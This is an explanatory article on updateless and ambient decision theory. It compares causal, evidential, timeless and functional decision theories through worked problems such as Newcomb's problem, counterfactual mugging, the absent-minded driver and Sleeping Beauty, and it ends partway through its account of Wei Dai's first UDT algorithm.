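# Updateless and ambient decision theory

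## Causal, evidential and timeless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is an account of rational choice that Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed in 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Under UDT, an agent acts on the policy that looked best before any evidence came in, even when the evidence it now has favours something else. In ambient decision theory, a variant by another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, the agent uses formal logic to work out what depends on its own decision. Both theories, and most of their vocabulary, came out of an older dispute about what it means for an act to have good consequences.

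### Expected utility

Decision theory is the study of what an agent should do, given what it believes and wants. A utility function represents the agent's wants by assigning a number to every possible outcome; in most of the problems below, that number is the dollar payoff. Probabilities represent the agent's beliefs. The expected utility of an act is the sum of every possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For example, a free ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails has an expected utility of 50.

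An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before taking any observation into account. Updating means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed. The agent rules out the possibilities that the observation excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. For example, the top card of a shuffled pack has a prior probability of 1/52 of being the ace of hearts, which rises to 1/26 if the agent sees that the card is red. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, such as "umbrella if the sky is grey, no umbrella if it is clear". With two possible observations and two actions there are four policies, and an agent can rank all four before it observes the sky.

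Almost everyone in the dispute agrees that a rational agent maximises expected utility. They disagree about which probability belongs in the sum. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, leave a gap there for the probability that outcome o would come about if the agent did a after observing x, and treat the rival theories as ways to fill it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) fill it like this:

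EDT: choose the a that maximises Σ U(o) · P(o | a, x)

CDT: choose the a that maximises Σ U(o) · P(o | do(a), x)

The vertical bar means "given that". An evidential agent treats its own act as news and picks the act that would be the best news. The do in the CDT line comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents the world as a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. To evaluate do(a), the agent cuts every arrow that leads into its act, sets the act to a, and recomputes only the act's effects. Whatever caused the act, or merely correlates with it, stays the same.

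Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a choice between picking up a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If we learn that a sensible person picked up the $1, we suspect she had a reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. But if she took the $100 and we ask what would have happened had she taken the $1 instead, we conclude that she would have been poorer.

### Newcomb's problem

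EDT and CDT agree in everyday cases but disagree in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the agent chooses, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy puts the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only that box.

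For an evidential agent, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, which makes the option worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is evidence that it is not: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So the agent takes one box. (The calculation needs some doubt on the agent's part. Conditioning on an act of probability zero is undefined, so an agent already certain that it will take both boxes has nothing to compare.)

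A causal agent reasons that its act cannot change what is in the box. Let p be the probability that the box is full. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so the causal agent takes both. The predictor has usually predicted this and left the box empty, so such agents leave with $11,000 on average.

The standard defence of causal decision theory is that the predictor rewards irrationality, so doing badly does not discredit a rational agent. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that one could rig a problem to reward agents who always pick the alphabetically first option, but Newcomb's predictor rewards a choice that anyone can make, however they arrive at it. This shows that the problem is fairer than the defence suggests. It does not quite refute the causal theorist, who can grant that one-boxers end up richer and still hold that each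 of them left $1,000 behind, because the contents of the opaque box were already fixed when they chose.

EDT has a problem case too. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines a gene that makes its carriers both fond of chewing gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum slightly lowers the risk of death. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew die, against 99% of those who abstain, and among non-carriers the figures are 8% and 11%. But most chewers are carriers, so chewing is evidence of having the gene. An evidential agent therefore abstains and gives up the protection, while a causal agent chews. Some evidential theorists reply that an agent who notices her own craving already has this evidence, so chewing adds none. Yudkowsky objects that even proponents of this "tickle defence" think it leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

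### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Predictors are exotic, but the same disagreement arises with nothing stranger than a duplicate. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents, each of whom knows that the other is identical. They cannot communicate. The payoffs, with the agent's own listed first, are:

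| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A causal agent assigns a fixed probability p to its copy cooperating. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so the agent defects. The copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1. An evidential agent treats its own choice as conclusive evidence of the copy's, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates.

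The argument for cooperating holds even when the opponent is a fairly unreliable copy, which answers the common objection that nobody meets an exact one. If the opponent matches the agent's move 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the evidential sum is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. Soares and Fallenstein agree with CDT that a programmer who can alter one of the two agents after the copying, but before the game, should make it defect. They object that CDT gives the same advice to an agent whose opponent will, by assumption, make the same move it does.

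### Dynamic consistency

Another way to judge a decision theory is by whether an agent that follows it is dynamically consistent, meaning that it never later wants to depart from the plan it preferred earlier. The test on LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* is whether the agent, given the chance to commit early, would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it will make in the moment.

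An agent that fails the test can lose money. Yudkowsky describes a game in which someone rolls a hundred-sided die at noon and stops if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, the prize depends on how a switch is set at five past. Y pays $2,400 for certain, and X pays $2,500 with probability 33/34. Before noon, Y gives a 34% chance of $2,400 and X gives a 33% chance of $2,500, and many people prefer X. If the switch starts at Y, they will pay a penny to move it to X. If the die then shows 34 or less, many of the same people prefer the certain $2,400 and pay another penny to move the switch back to Y, so they have lost two cents and the switch is at its original setting.

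CDT shows a similar reversal in Newcomb's problem. If a causal agent is offered, before the predictor makes her prediction, a binding resolution to take one box, it accepts, because the resolution will cause her to fill the box. After she has left, it wants to take both. Causal theorists reply that the agent has not changed its mind, because resolving early affects what is in the box and deciding late does not. Yudkowsky answers that the predictor reads early and late deciders equally well, so an agent who takes one box receives the same money whenever it decides. He admits that this answer "only thinly conceals the root of the disagreement", because it counts outcomes and ignores what causes them, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether one may ignore that.

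Yudkowsky also constructs a counterpart to Newcomb's problem for EDT. Subjects in a trial drink one of two sodas without knowing which. One gives them an unconscious taste for chocolate ice cream and earns them $1,000,000 after the trial; the other gives them a taste for vanilla and earns nothing. Anyone who then eats vanilla gets $1,000. Choices match sodas 90% of the time. When offered the ice cream, an evidential agent values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so it eats chocolate. If asked to commit before drinking, it commits to vanilla, because the commitment is no evidence about the soda. Yudkowsky tried both puzzles on four friends. Three took one box and all four settled on vanilla, one of them after first saying chocolate. The sample is tiny, but neither EDT nor CDT produces the combination of one-boxing and vanilla, and an agent that chooses this way needs no advance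 commitment in either puzzle.

### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory (TDT) to yield that combination from a single rule. His summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. Suppose an engineer knows the exact initial state of each but has not done the multiplication. If she hears that the display on Mars reads 56,088, she will immediately expect 56,088 on Venus. Yet under the usual rules for causal graphs, someone who knows all the causes of two events should learn nothing about one from the other. The engineer knew all the physical facts but not the product, so Yudkowsky gives the product its own node in the graph, with arrows to both displays.

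An agent's decision is the output of a computation too. TDT gives this output a node, which we can label C, and performs Pearl's surgery there. In the notation used above:

TDT: choose the a that maximises Σ U(o) · P(o | do(C = a), x)

CDT evaluates a choice by setting the physical act independently of its causes. TDT instead sets C, the result of the agent's reasoning, which also changes the result everywhere else the same reasoning occurs. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has worked out this result, so setting C to "one box" makes the box 99% likely to be full. The expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copy's move also depends on C, so cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. A gene for throat abscesses does not compute the agent's choice, so no arrow runs from C to the gene, and TDT recommends chewing gum.

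This creates a problem because a deterministic computation has only one output, so all but one of the scenarios the agent considers are logically impossible, in the way that 123 × 456 = 56,089 is impossible. Yudkowsky answers that the agent does not yet know which scenarios are impossible. This explains how the agent can deliberate, but not how to determine what else would be different in an impossible world. The textbook puzzles specify these dependencies. For the general case, Yudkowsky conceded in his summary that the theory had visible gaps, and eight years later he and Soares still listed discovering such dependencies as perhaps their largest open problem.

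Like the older theories, TDT conditions on the observation x. The agent first updates on what it has seen, then picks the best output for the situation it is in. UDT differs from TDT in omitting this update.

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares replaced TDT with functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent also sets the output of its decision function, but it responds to an observation by working out what the function should return on that input, without conditioning on the observation. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that ranks whole policies. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes FDT as updatelessness combined with a logical notion of causation.

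### Programs that reason about themselves

Talk of "the computation the agent is running" assumes that an agent can refer to its own program. The simplest way to arrange this is to give the program its source code as data. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) frames the decision problem as that of an algorithm that has its source code S and a string X of memories and sensory data, and must choose an output string Y. A programmer can also build the description into the program, without an infinite regress, by a technique called quining. The program consists of a stored text and some instructions. The stored text is a copy of the instructions with a blank in it, and the instructions tell the machine to fill the blank with the stored text itself, in quotation marks. The result is an exact copy of the complete source code. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938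 guarantees that this works for programs in general, whatever else they do with the copy. An agent that has its source code must still work out what it will decide.

An agent can search for proofs of what follows from its code. A formal proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A machine can check such a list, and can search for proofs by generating every possible list in order of length. Peano arithmetic is the standard axiom system for the whole numbers. Its axioms state that zero does not come after any number, that different numbers have different successors, how addition and multiplication proceed step by step, and that a property holds of all numbers if it holds of zero and passes from each number to the next. To prove 1 + 1 = 2, write 1 as S(0), "the successor of zero". One axiom turns S(0) + S(0) into S(S(0)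 + 0), and another reduces S(0) + 0 to S(0), which leaves S(S(0)), or 2. Programs and their runs can be coded as numbers, so "this program outputs 1" is also a statement of arithmetic, and an agent can search for proofs about itself. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, treat proof search as one of two routes to a formal decision theory. The other route uses graphs of the kind Yudkowsky uses.

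### The proposals of 2009 and 2010

Work on updateless theories began with *Counterfactual Mugging*, a problem that Nesov posted on 19 March 2009 according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. In it, a predictor asks an agent for $100 after a coin lands tails. Had the coin landed heads, the predictor would have paid $10,000 to an agent who would pay after tails. Dai's first post followed on 13 August. He wrote that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish TDT soon, and that he had decided to assemble an alternative from ideas already circulating on the forum. Yudkowsky posted his own summary within a week, and in it he credited Nesov and Dai with possibly having solved one of the problems that TDT left open.

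In February 2010, Dai revised his procedure so that the agent chooses a whole policy at once. Yudkowsky's long paper on TDT came out the same year. In August 2010, Vladimir Slepnev's post *What a reduction of "could" could look like* described an agent that finds the consequences of its actions by proving theorems about its own program. Nesov built on this post and Dai's work in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), which explained how an agent can control a program that takes no input and has no explicit place for the agent's choice. LessWrong calls this line of work *ambient decision theory* and defines it as a variant of UDT that uses first-order logic in place of the unspecified "mathematical intuition module" on which Dai's agent relies.

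## Problems in which updating on evidence costs the agent

### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov's counterfactual mugging is the simplest case in which an agent does worse because it updates. A predictor who never lies asks the agent for $100 if a fair coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, she pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid after tails. *Counterfactual Mugging* specifies that handing over the money changes nothing else, so an agent that sees tails gets no later reward for paying.

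Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent has seen tails and updated, it assigns heads probability zero, so paying is worth −$100. A CDT agent refuses because paying causes a loss of $100. An EDT agent refuses because, given tails, paying is evidence only that it is $100 poorer. A TDT agent treats the prediction and the choice as outputs of the same computation, but it also refuses, because it conditions on tails first and the prediction earns nothing in the worlds that remain. A predictor who foresees these refusals gives all three agents nothing after heads.

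The post *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 0.5 in the first sum comes from. It is the probability the agent assigned before it heard how the coin fell. An agent that updates no longer has that probability to use in the calculation. If the predictor uses an obscure mathematical fact instead of a coin, it is less clear that the agent was ever justified in assigning 0.5.

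However, CDT and EDT agents would both accept a binding commitment to pay if someone offered it early enough. LessWrong's page on UDT explains when, assuming that the predictor scans the agent and later runs the scan as a simulation. A CDT agent accepts if it gets the offer before the scan, because its commitment will cause the simulation to pay. It declines if the offer comes after the scan but before the coin is visible. By then the commitment can't affect the simulation and only adds an even chance of losing $100, an expected loss of $50. An EDT agent accepts at any time until it learns the result, because its commitment is evidence about what the simulation will do. This assumes that the agent regards its choice as correlated with the simulation's. Most statements of the problem stipulate the correlation, but EDT does not guarantee it.

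In counterfactual mugging, the agent's preference reverses because its probabilities change, while what it wants stays the same. Economists explain a different kind of reversal by impatience. Someone who discounts the future hyperbolically may prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, then switch to the $100 when it is about to arrive. Discounting at a constant rate prevents this reversal, but changing the discount rate would not prevent the one in counterfactual mugging.

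The predictor does not have to be perfect for this result to hold. If she is right with probability a, a policy of paying is worth 5,000a − 50 and a policy of refusing is worth 5,000(1 − a), so paying is better whenever a is greater than 50.5%.

The case is hard because an agent that pays after tails ends up poorer than one that refuses, and some philosophers conclude that refusing is correct. The forum's reference page *Counterfactual Mugging* reports a distinction between "all-upside" updatelessness, which leaves the agent better off however things turn out, and "mixed-upside" updatelessness, which helps in some cases and hurts in others. Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside, but two changes remove the downside.

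In a symmetric version, the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. Agents that pay gain $9,900 either way, and agents that refuse gain nothing. An evidential agent will also pay if it expects to make the same choice after heads as after tails, so this case supports updatelessness less than it seems to.

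The other change is to let the agent bet on the coin in advance. An agent that intends to pay the mugger bets $5,050 on tails at even odds. It then gains $4,950 whether the coin lands heads ($10,000 − $5,050) or tails ($5,050 − $100). But the agent must know about the mugging in advance to place this bet, and if it knows, it could have committed itself to pay instead.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

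In counterfactual mugging the agent learns that the good outcome is out of reach. It can also lose by learning that the good outcome has already arrived. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, discusses a form of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. To make the problem exact, suppose that the predictor fills the large box if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the $1,000 behind. As before, she is right 99% of the time. There are two possible observations and two actions, so there are four policies:

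| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Worth in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only the large box | Take only the large box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only the large box | $10,010 |

A causal agent takes both boxes, as it does in the original problem, but here an evidential agent does too. In the original problem, the evidential agent left the $1,000 because taking one box was evidence that the million was there. Now it can see the million, so its choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains, and $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000. The predictor foresees this, so the evidential agent usually finds the large box empty.

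Casper counts this as a failure of both theories because he judges a decision theory by whether a utility maximiser would want to commit to it beforehand. A causal theorist who rejects that standard will say, as in the original problem, that the agent did the best it could with the boxes it found.

The best policy depends on the predictor's exact rule. If she fills the box only for agents that would leave the $1,000 whatever they saw, the best policy is to take only the large box even when it is visibly empty. The 1% of agents that follow this policy and still find the box empty get nothing. A commenter on cousin_it (2010), *Another attempt to explain UDT*, which Slepnev posted under his forum name, draws this conclusion about a box whose contents the agent already knows, saying that the agent takes the empty box so that there will be possible worlds in which it is full. The calculation is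 the same as in the table above, though readers who found it obvious there may hesitate here.

Casper also points out that the transparent problem has the same structure as Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. A driver who is an excellent judge of character finds a traveller stranded in the desert, and will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him on arrival. Once she is in town, paying gains her nothing. If she is the kind of person who would then refuse, he leaves her in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares list this problem, which requires only a shrewd driver rather than a near-perfect predictor, among those in which FDT does better than both CDT and EDT.

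### A card game about keeping a secret

In the problems so far, somebody deliberately rewards a disposition. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a game in which the same structure arises from an ordinary wish for privacy. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² if the card is Low and (1 − p)² if it is High, so he does best to state what he really believes. Bob understands how Alice thinks but cannot see her during the game.

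Alice draws Low. If she shows the card, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it, and Bob knows that she hides every card, he says ½ and she loses 25 cents. Therefore, if Alice updates on her card, she shows it.

But Bob knows she would have shown a Low card. When she draws High and keeps it hidden, he infers that the card is not Low, says 1, and she loses $1. Showing Low cards costs her nothing half the time and $1 the other half, an average of 50 cents. Never showing a card costs her 25 cents whatever she draws, so before the deal she would want to commit visibly to never showing one.

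Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging, and the payoffs support this. Alice gives up 25 cents by hiding a Low card, but she then loses 75 cents less when she draws High. According to the forum's reference page on *Counterfactual Mugging*, Garrabrant prefers the card game because the mugging feels like an attempt to trick the agent, while in the card game the agent creates the situation herself to withhold information.

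### The absent-minded driver

An agent can also be unsure what day it is, or which of several identical copies it is. Philosophers call beliefs about one's own place in the world self-locating. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein devised a well-known example in which merely reaching a decision point seems to give the agent a reason to abandon a good plan.

A driver on his way home will pass two exits that look the same. At the second he will not remember having passed the first. Leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. Because he cannot tell the exits apart, his policy can only be a probability p of continuing at any exit he reaches. Its expected payoff is

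4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A driver who always continues gets only 1, and one who always leaves gets 0.

Now he reaches an exit. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so he assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first. He then looks for the best p again. His expected payoff is 4p − 3p² if he is at the first exit, as before, and 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p if he is at the second. Weighting these by 3/5 and 2/5 gives 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p², which is highest at p = 1/3, so he decides to leave more often than he had planned. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at both exits averages only 1. Revising his plan has reduced his expected payoff by a quarter, even though he learned nothing he did not expect.

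The game theorists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that the revision rests on a mistake. A driver at an exit chooses what to do at that exit only. He must take what he does at the other exit as given, while knowing that the same reasoning will apply there. Let q be the probability with which he continues at the other exit. The chance that he is now at the first is 1/(1 + q), and continuing here with probability p is worth

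[4q + p(4 − 6q)] / (1 + q)

If q is below 2/3, he does best to continue for certain, and if q is above 2/3, he does best to leave. The term in p vanishes only at q = 2/3, so he has no reason to depart from his original plan of 2/3.

This reply shows that the naive calculation counts the effect at the second exit twice. When the driver imagined himself at the first exit, he let p stand for his conduct at both exits, which already included that effect. He then added it again when he imagined himself at the second. The example therefore shows that a driver who updates has to be careful about what he is choosing, not that he must do badly. An updateless driver is less likely to make this mistake, because he maximises 4p − 3p² once and follows the result.

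### Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem

Careful bookkeeping does not always prevent this kind of reversal. A LessWrong member who writes as Psy-Kosh proposed a problem that produces it without amnesia, copies or predictors. The problem is "non-anthropic" because anthropic reasoning usually means drawing conclusions from one's own existence, and nobody's existence is in doubt here.

Ten people who all want to raise money for the same charity sit in separate rooms. An organiser tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he picks one of them at random as a decider, and if it lands tails, he picks nine. Each decider learns only that she is a decider, and answers "yea" or "nay". If every decider says nay, the charity gets $700. If every decider says yea, it gets $1,000 after tails but only $100 after heads. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

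Beforehand, all ten would agree on nay, because a policy of yea is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550, while nay guarantees $700. Then someone learns that she is a decider. That was nine times as likely after tails as after heads, so her probability for tails rises to 0.9. Yea now appears to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, and she switches. If everyone reasons this way, the charity averages $550.

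Her probability of 0.9 is correct, and if she could bet on the coin for her own profit, she should accept anything better than nine-to-one odds. She goes wrong by combining that probability with the full effect of a joint decision. After tails, all nine deciders credit themselves with the whole $1,000, although the probability of 0.9 already reflects that there are nine of them. If each takes credit for only a ninth of what the group achieves after tails, yea is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 and nay is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140, the same ratio as $550 to $700.

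The approach that worked for the driver, taking everyone else's conduct as given, does not settle this case. If a decider expects the others to say nay, then saying nay is worth $700 to her and saying yea only $10, because after tails the answers would differ. If she expects the others to say yea, yea is worth $910 and nay $70. Either answer is stable once everybody expects it. A group that reasons causally can keep to nay if it settled on nay beforehand, but the updated probabilities give it no reason to prefer nay. An evidential decider who assumes that all the others will answer as she does compares $910 for yea with $700 for nay and abandons the plan.

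### Anthropic decision theory

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) tries to find the right decision in such cases without first settling what probabilities the agent should have. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If a fair coin lands heads, they do not wake her again. If it lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her once more on Tuesday. "Halfers" say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake. "Thirders" say 1/3, because heads accounts for only one of three wakings that she cannot tell apart.

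Armstrong offers her, at every waking, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. Suppose she puts any profit towards a single cause. On Sunday she can work out that a policy of buying at price x will earn 2(1 − x) after tails, when she buys twice, and lose x after heads. Its expected value is 1 − 1.5x, so she wants to buy at any price below 67p.

After she wakes, the most she will pay depends on both her probabilities and her decision theory. A causal Beauty counts only the coupon in front of her. An evidential Beauty assumes that if she buys now she buys at every waking. The same arithmetic then gives these maximum prices:

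| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 50p | 67p |
| Evidential | 67p | 80p |

The evidential halfer and the causal thirder both match the Sunday plan, which fits Armstrong's remark that they generally act alike. The causal halfer turns down good bargains. The evidential thirder makes the same mistake as Psy-Kosh's deciders and counts the second waking twice, once in her probability and once in the number of coupons. At 75p she buys, with an expected loss of 12.5p by the Sunday calculation. Stastny (2023), in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, notes that the causal halfer and the evidential thirder can each be offered a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

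Armstrong concludes that we cannot infer from Beauty's choices which probabilities she has, and that a theory of what she should do need not include them. His anthropic decision theory relies on a "linking", a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if the agents' believing it makes it true. For identical agents, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "we will decide differently" is not, because identical agents who both believe it will still decide alike. An agent following this theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility given the linking, using the probabilities an outsider would assign.

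Under this rule, Beauty buys at any price below 67p. In Psy-Kosh's problem, the rule recommends nay. The assumption that all deciders will answer alike is self-confirming for people who reason in the same way, and an outsider gives heads and tails equal probability, so the expected value is $550 for yea and $700 for nay.

The recommendations also depend on what the agent values. If Beauty cares about the average welfare of her waking selves, buying at price x at every waking has an expected value of ½(1 − x) − ½x, so she should pay at most 50p. If she cares about their total welfare, her limit is 67p. If she is selfish, her limit is again one of these two, depending on whether she identifies herself by bodily or psychological continuity. So two people who bet like a halfer and a thirder may disagree about values rather than probabilities.

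Armstrong regards his theory as an anthropic version of the more general UDT and FDT. He claims that following it brings certain gains, but not that it is the ideal theory of rational choice. When the agents differ, they may want different shares of the gains from cooperating, so the theory needs an agreed method for dividing them.

### From Psy-Kosh's problem to counterfactual mugging

cousin_it puts the updateless treatment of Sleeping Beauty in one line: "You're all your copies at once." Until Beauty learns what day it is, she should act as if it were both. A reader objected that in counterfactual mugging the agent *has* learned which way the coin fell. cousin_it answered that an updateless agent gives no weight to being in the tails world, and simply adds up the results in both. That is a correct account of UDT, but it gives an agent who cares about the difference no reason to stop caring.

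By one argument, counterfactual mugging is only an extreme form of Psy-Kosh's problem, so anyone who answers nay there should also pay the mugger. Imagine a large group whose members share a purse and all reason alike. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks a randomly chosen fraction 1 − ε of the members whether to pay, and takes $100 from the purse if they agree. If it lands heads, she asks only a fraction ε, and adds $10,000 to the purse if they agree.

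A policy of agreeing is worth $4,950 in advance, whatever ε is. A member the predictor asks assigns probability ε to heads, so her updated estimate is 10,000ε − 100(1 − ε). This is $910 when ε is 0.1 and negative when ε is less than 1/101. When ε is 0, the estimate is −$100, and the predictor asks nobody after heads and has to rely on a forecast, as in counterfactual mugging.

The updated estimate also falls smoothly to its final value, so continuity alone does not decide the matter. But that estimate includes the same double counting that misled Psy-Kosh's deciders. If each of N members takes credit only for her share of the group's decision, agreeing is worth −100/N + 10,000/N = 9,900/N to her for every ε above zero. At zero the second term disappears and the value jumps to −100/N. So an agent who updates, but shares credit in a way that gets Psy-Kosh's problem right, must agree to pay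 when one member in a billion would be asked after heads and refuse when none would be.

Such an agent can defend the jump by pointing out that as long as ε is above zero, some real person gives the answer after heads, and the member deciding now might be that person. When ε is zero, she cannot be that person, and only the predictor's forecast connects her answer to the $10,000. A causal theorist will find this the natural place to draw the line, but it will seem weak to someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem because they think a reliable forecast is as good as the act itself. The argument is therefore most persuasive to people who accept Newcomb-style dependence but had hoped to combine it with updating.

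### Different reasons for being updateless

These problems support updatelessness for different reasons, and those reasons do not all favour the same behaviour. Besides Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and Sleeping Beauty, *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (Dai, 2012) includes several puzzles that have little to do with keeping commitments: how to decide if all possible worlds exist, how to specify an agent that cares about the external world and not just its sensory inputs, how to make reasonable decisions that depend on unproved mathematics, and what a decision is.

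In the discussion below the list, Dai says he had been writing since 1997 about how people would handle probabilities once minds could be copied. Before UDT, he had considered the idea that the physical state of the universe never changes and that a decision only selects which branch one's consciousness continues into. One reader objected that such questions about survival need no special decision theory once a person has settled what she values. Dai answered that UDT had let him understand what decisions are and how the world can depend on them. For him, doing well at counterfactual mugging was part of a larger attempt to explain what choosing is.

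Stastny asks what could persuade someone who is not already updateless to act as if she were. One reason is commitment, since an agent that expects problems like counterfactual mugging can resolve now to do whatever it would have committed to. Stastny calls the result "Son of CDT" or "Son of EDT", depending on the theory the agent followed when it resolved. The two can differ if the predictor made her prediction before the agent resolved. Son of CDT then refuses to pay, because the resolution cannot have caused the prediction, while Son of EDT may pay, because the resolution is evidence of what the predictor predicted. Neither gives an agent a reason to pay if it was "born into" the problem and never had a chance to resolve anything.

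An agent may also care about what happens in the world where the coin fell heads, perhaps because it believes that this world exists. An evidential or timeless agent that cares in this way can pay without any earlier commitment, even if it was born into the problem, as long as it thinks a counterpart is likely enough to face the other side of the coin. Caring about the other world gives an ordinary causal agent no reason to pay, because its payment after tails causes nothing there.

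In a comment on *SUDT: a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics*, Dai writes that he is no longer sure UDT answers counterfactual mugging correctly, because UDT is incompatible with selfishness. If an updateless agent is copied, both copies will care equally about the first copy, whereas each copy of a selfish person would care about herself.

Another of Stastny's reasons is that the agent might be inside the predictor's simulation. If the predictor simulates the agent once to make her forecast, an agent that hears "tails" might assign even odds to being the simulation. If it is the simulation, its answer decides whether the real agent gets $10,000, so even a causal agent can pay. LessWrong's claim that CDT and EDT refuse to pay assumes that the agent gives this possibility no weight.

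But this reasoning is fragile. Stastny notes that the predictor is no longer perfectly honest, since she tells the simulation that the coin fell tails when it fell heads. A crude simulation of a complex agent might not behave like the original. The predictor could also simulate an agent that reasons in the same way but has a different goal, and so doesn't want to enrich the real agent.

The number of simulations matters too. Suppose she asks for $101 after tails, pays only $100 after heads, and runs two simulations to make her forecast. A policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. An agent that assigns probability 1/3 to each of its three possible positions values paying at (2 × $100 − $101)/3 = $33, so it pays.

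Someone can also arrive at UDT by rejecting CDT for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, rejecting EDT for its own bad cases, and then doubting any theory that needs probabilities for which copy of herself she is or which moment she is in. Stastny finds the last step most persuasive, because such probabilities can lead to losing bets. He adds that someone who uses UDT must still choose a prior and decide whether to ignore mathematical facts she already knows as well as the results of coin tosses.

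## Dai's first algorithm, UDT 1.0

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai proposed a procedure for making updateless decisions. It is now called UDT 1.0 to distinguish it from his 2010 revision. As before, S is the agent's source code, X is its memories and sensory data, and Y is the output it has to choose. The agent can't choose Y by running S, because the question is what S should be.

### The procedure step by step

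Dai starts with the mathematical consequences of a choice. Suppose that S, given X, returns Y rather than Z. Every program that calls S with input X then receives Y, which affects the rest of its run. A program that contains no copy of S can also depend on the choice, for example by calling a different routine that always gives the same answer as S, or one that gives only the first bit of S's answer. Yudkowsky's two calculators depend on each other in the same way, but he represented the dependence with a graph.

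To get from mathematics to the physical world, Dai treats the universe as a program that calls S somewhere in its run. An agent that is unsure which universe it inhabits needs a list of such programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on. Its utility function U assigns a number to every combined record of how all of them run. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates the procedure more formally:

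1. The agent receives the input X.
2. For each output Y, a "mathematical intuition" M assigns a probability M(X, Y, E) to every combined record E. This is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent answered X with Y.
3. The agent computes the expected utility of each output, Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), by summing over all the records.
4. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

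The agent uses X only as the input it must respond to, never to rule out programs on the list. For simplicity, Dai describes a brute-force search over outputs, but he expects a real agent to find the best one by a cleverer method.

### The formula beside EDT's

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, a paper about when agents would choose to keep their own properties over time, compress the procedure into one line. Let π be the agent's own policy, so that π(x) is its response to observation x. In the notation used earlier for the other theories, the evidential and updateless rules are:

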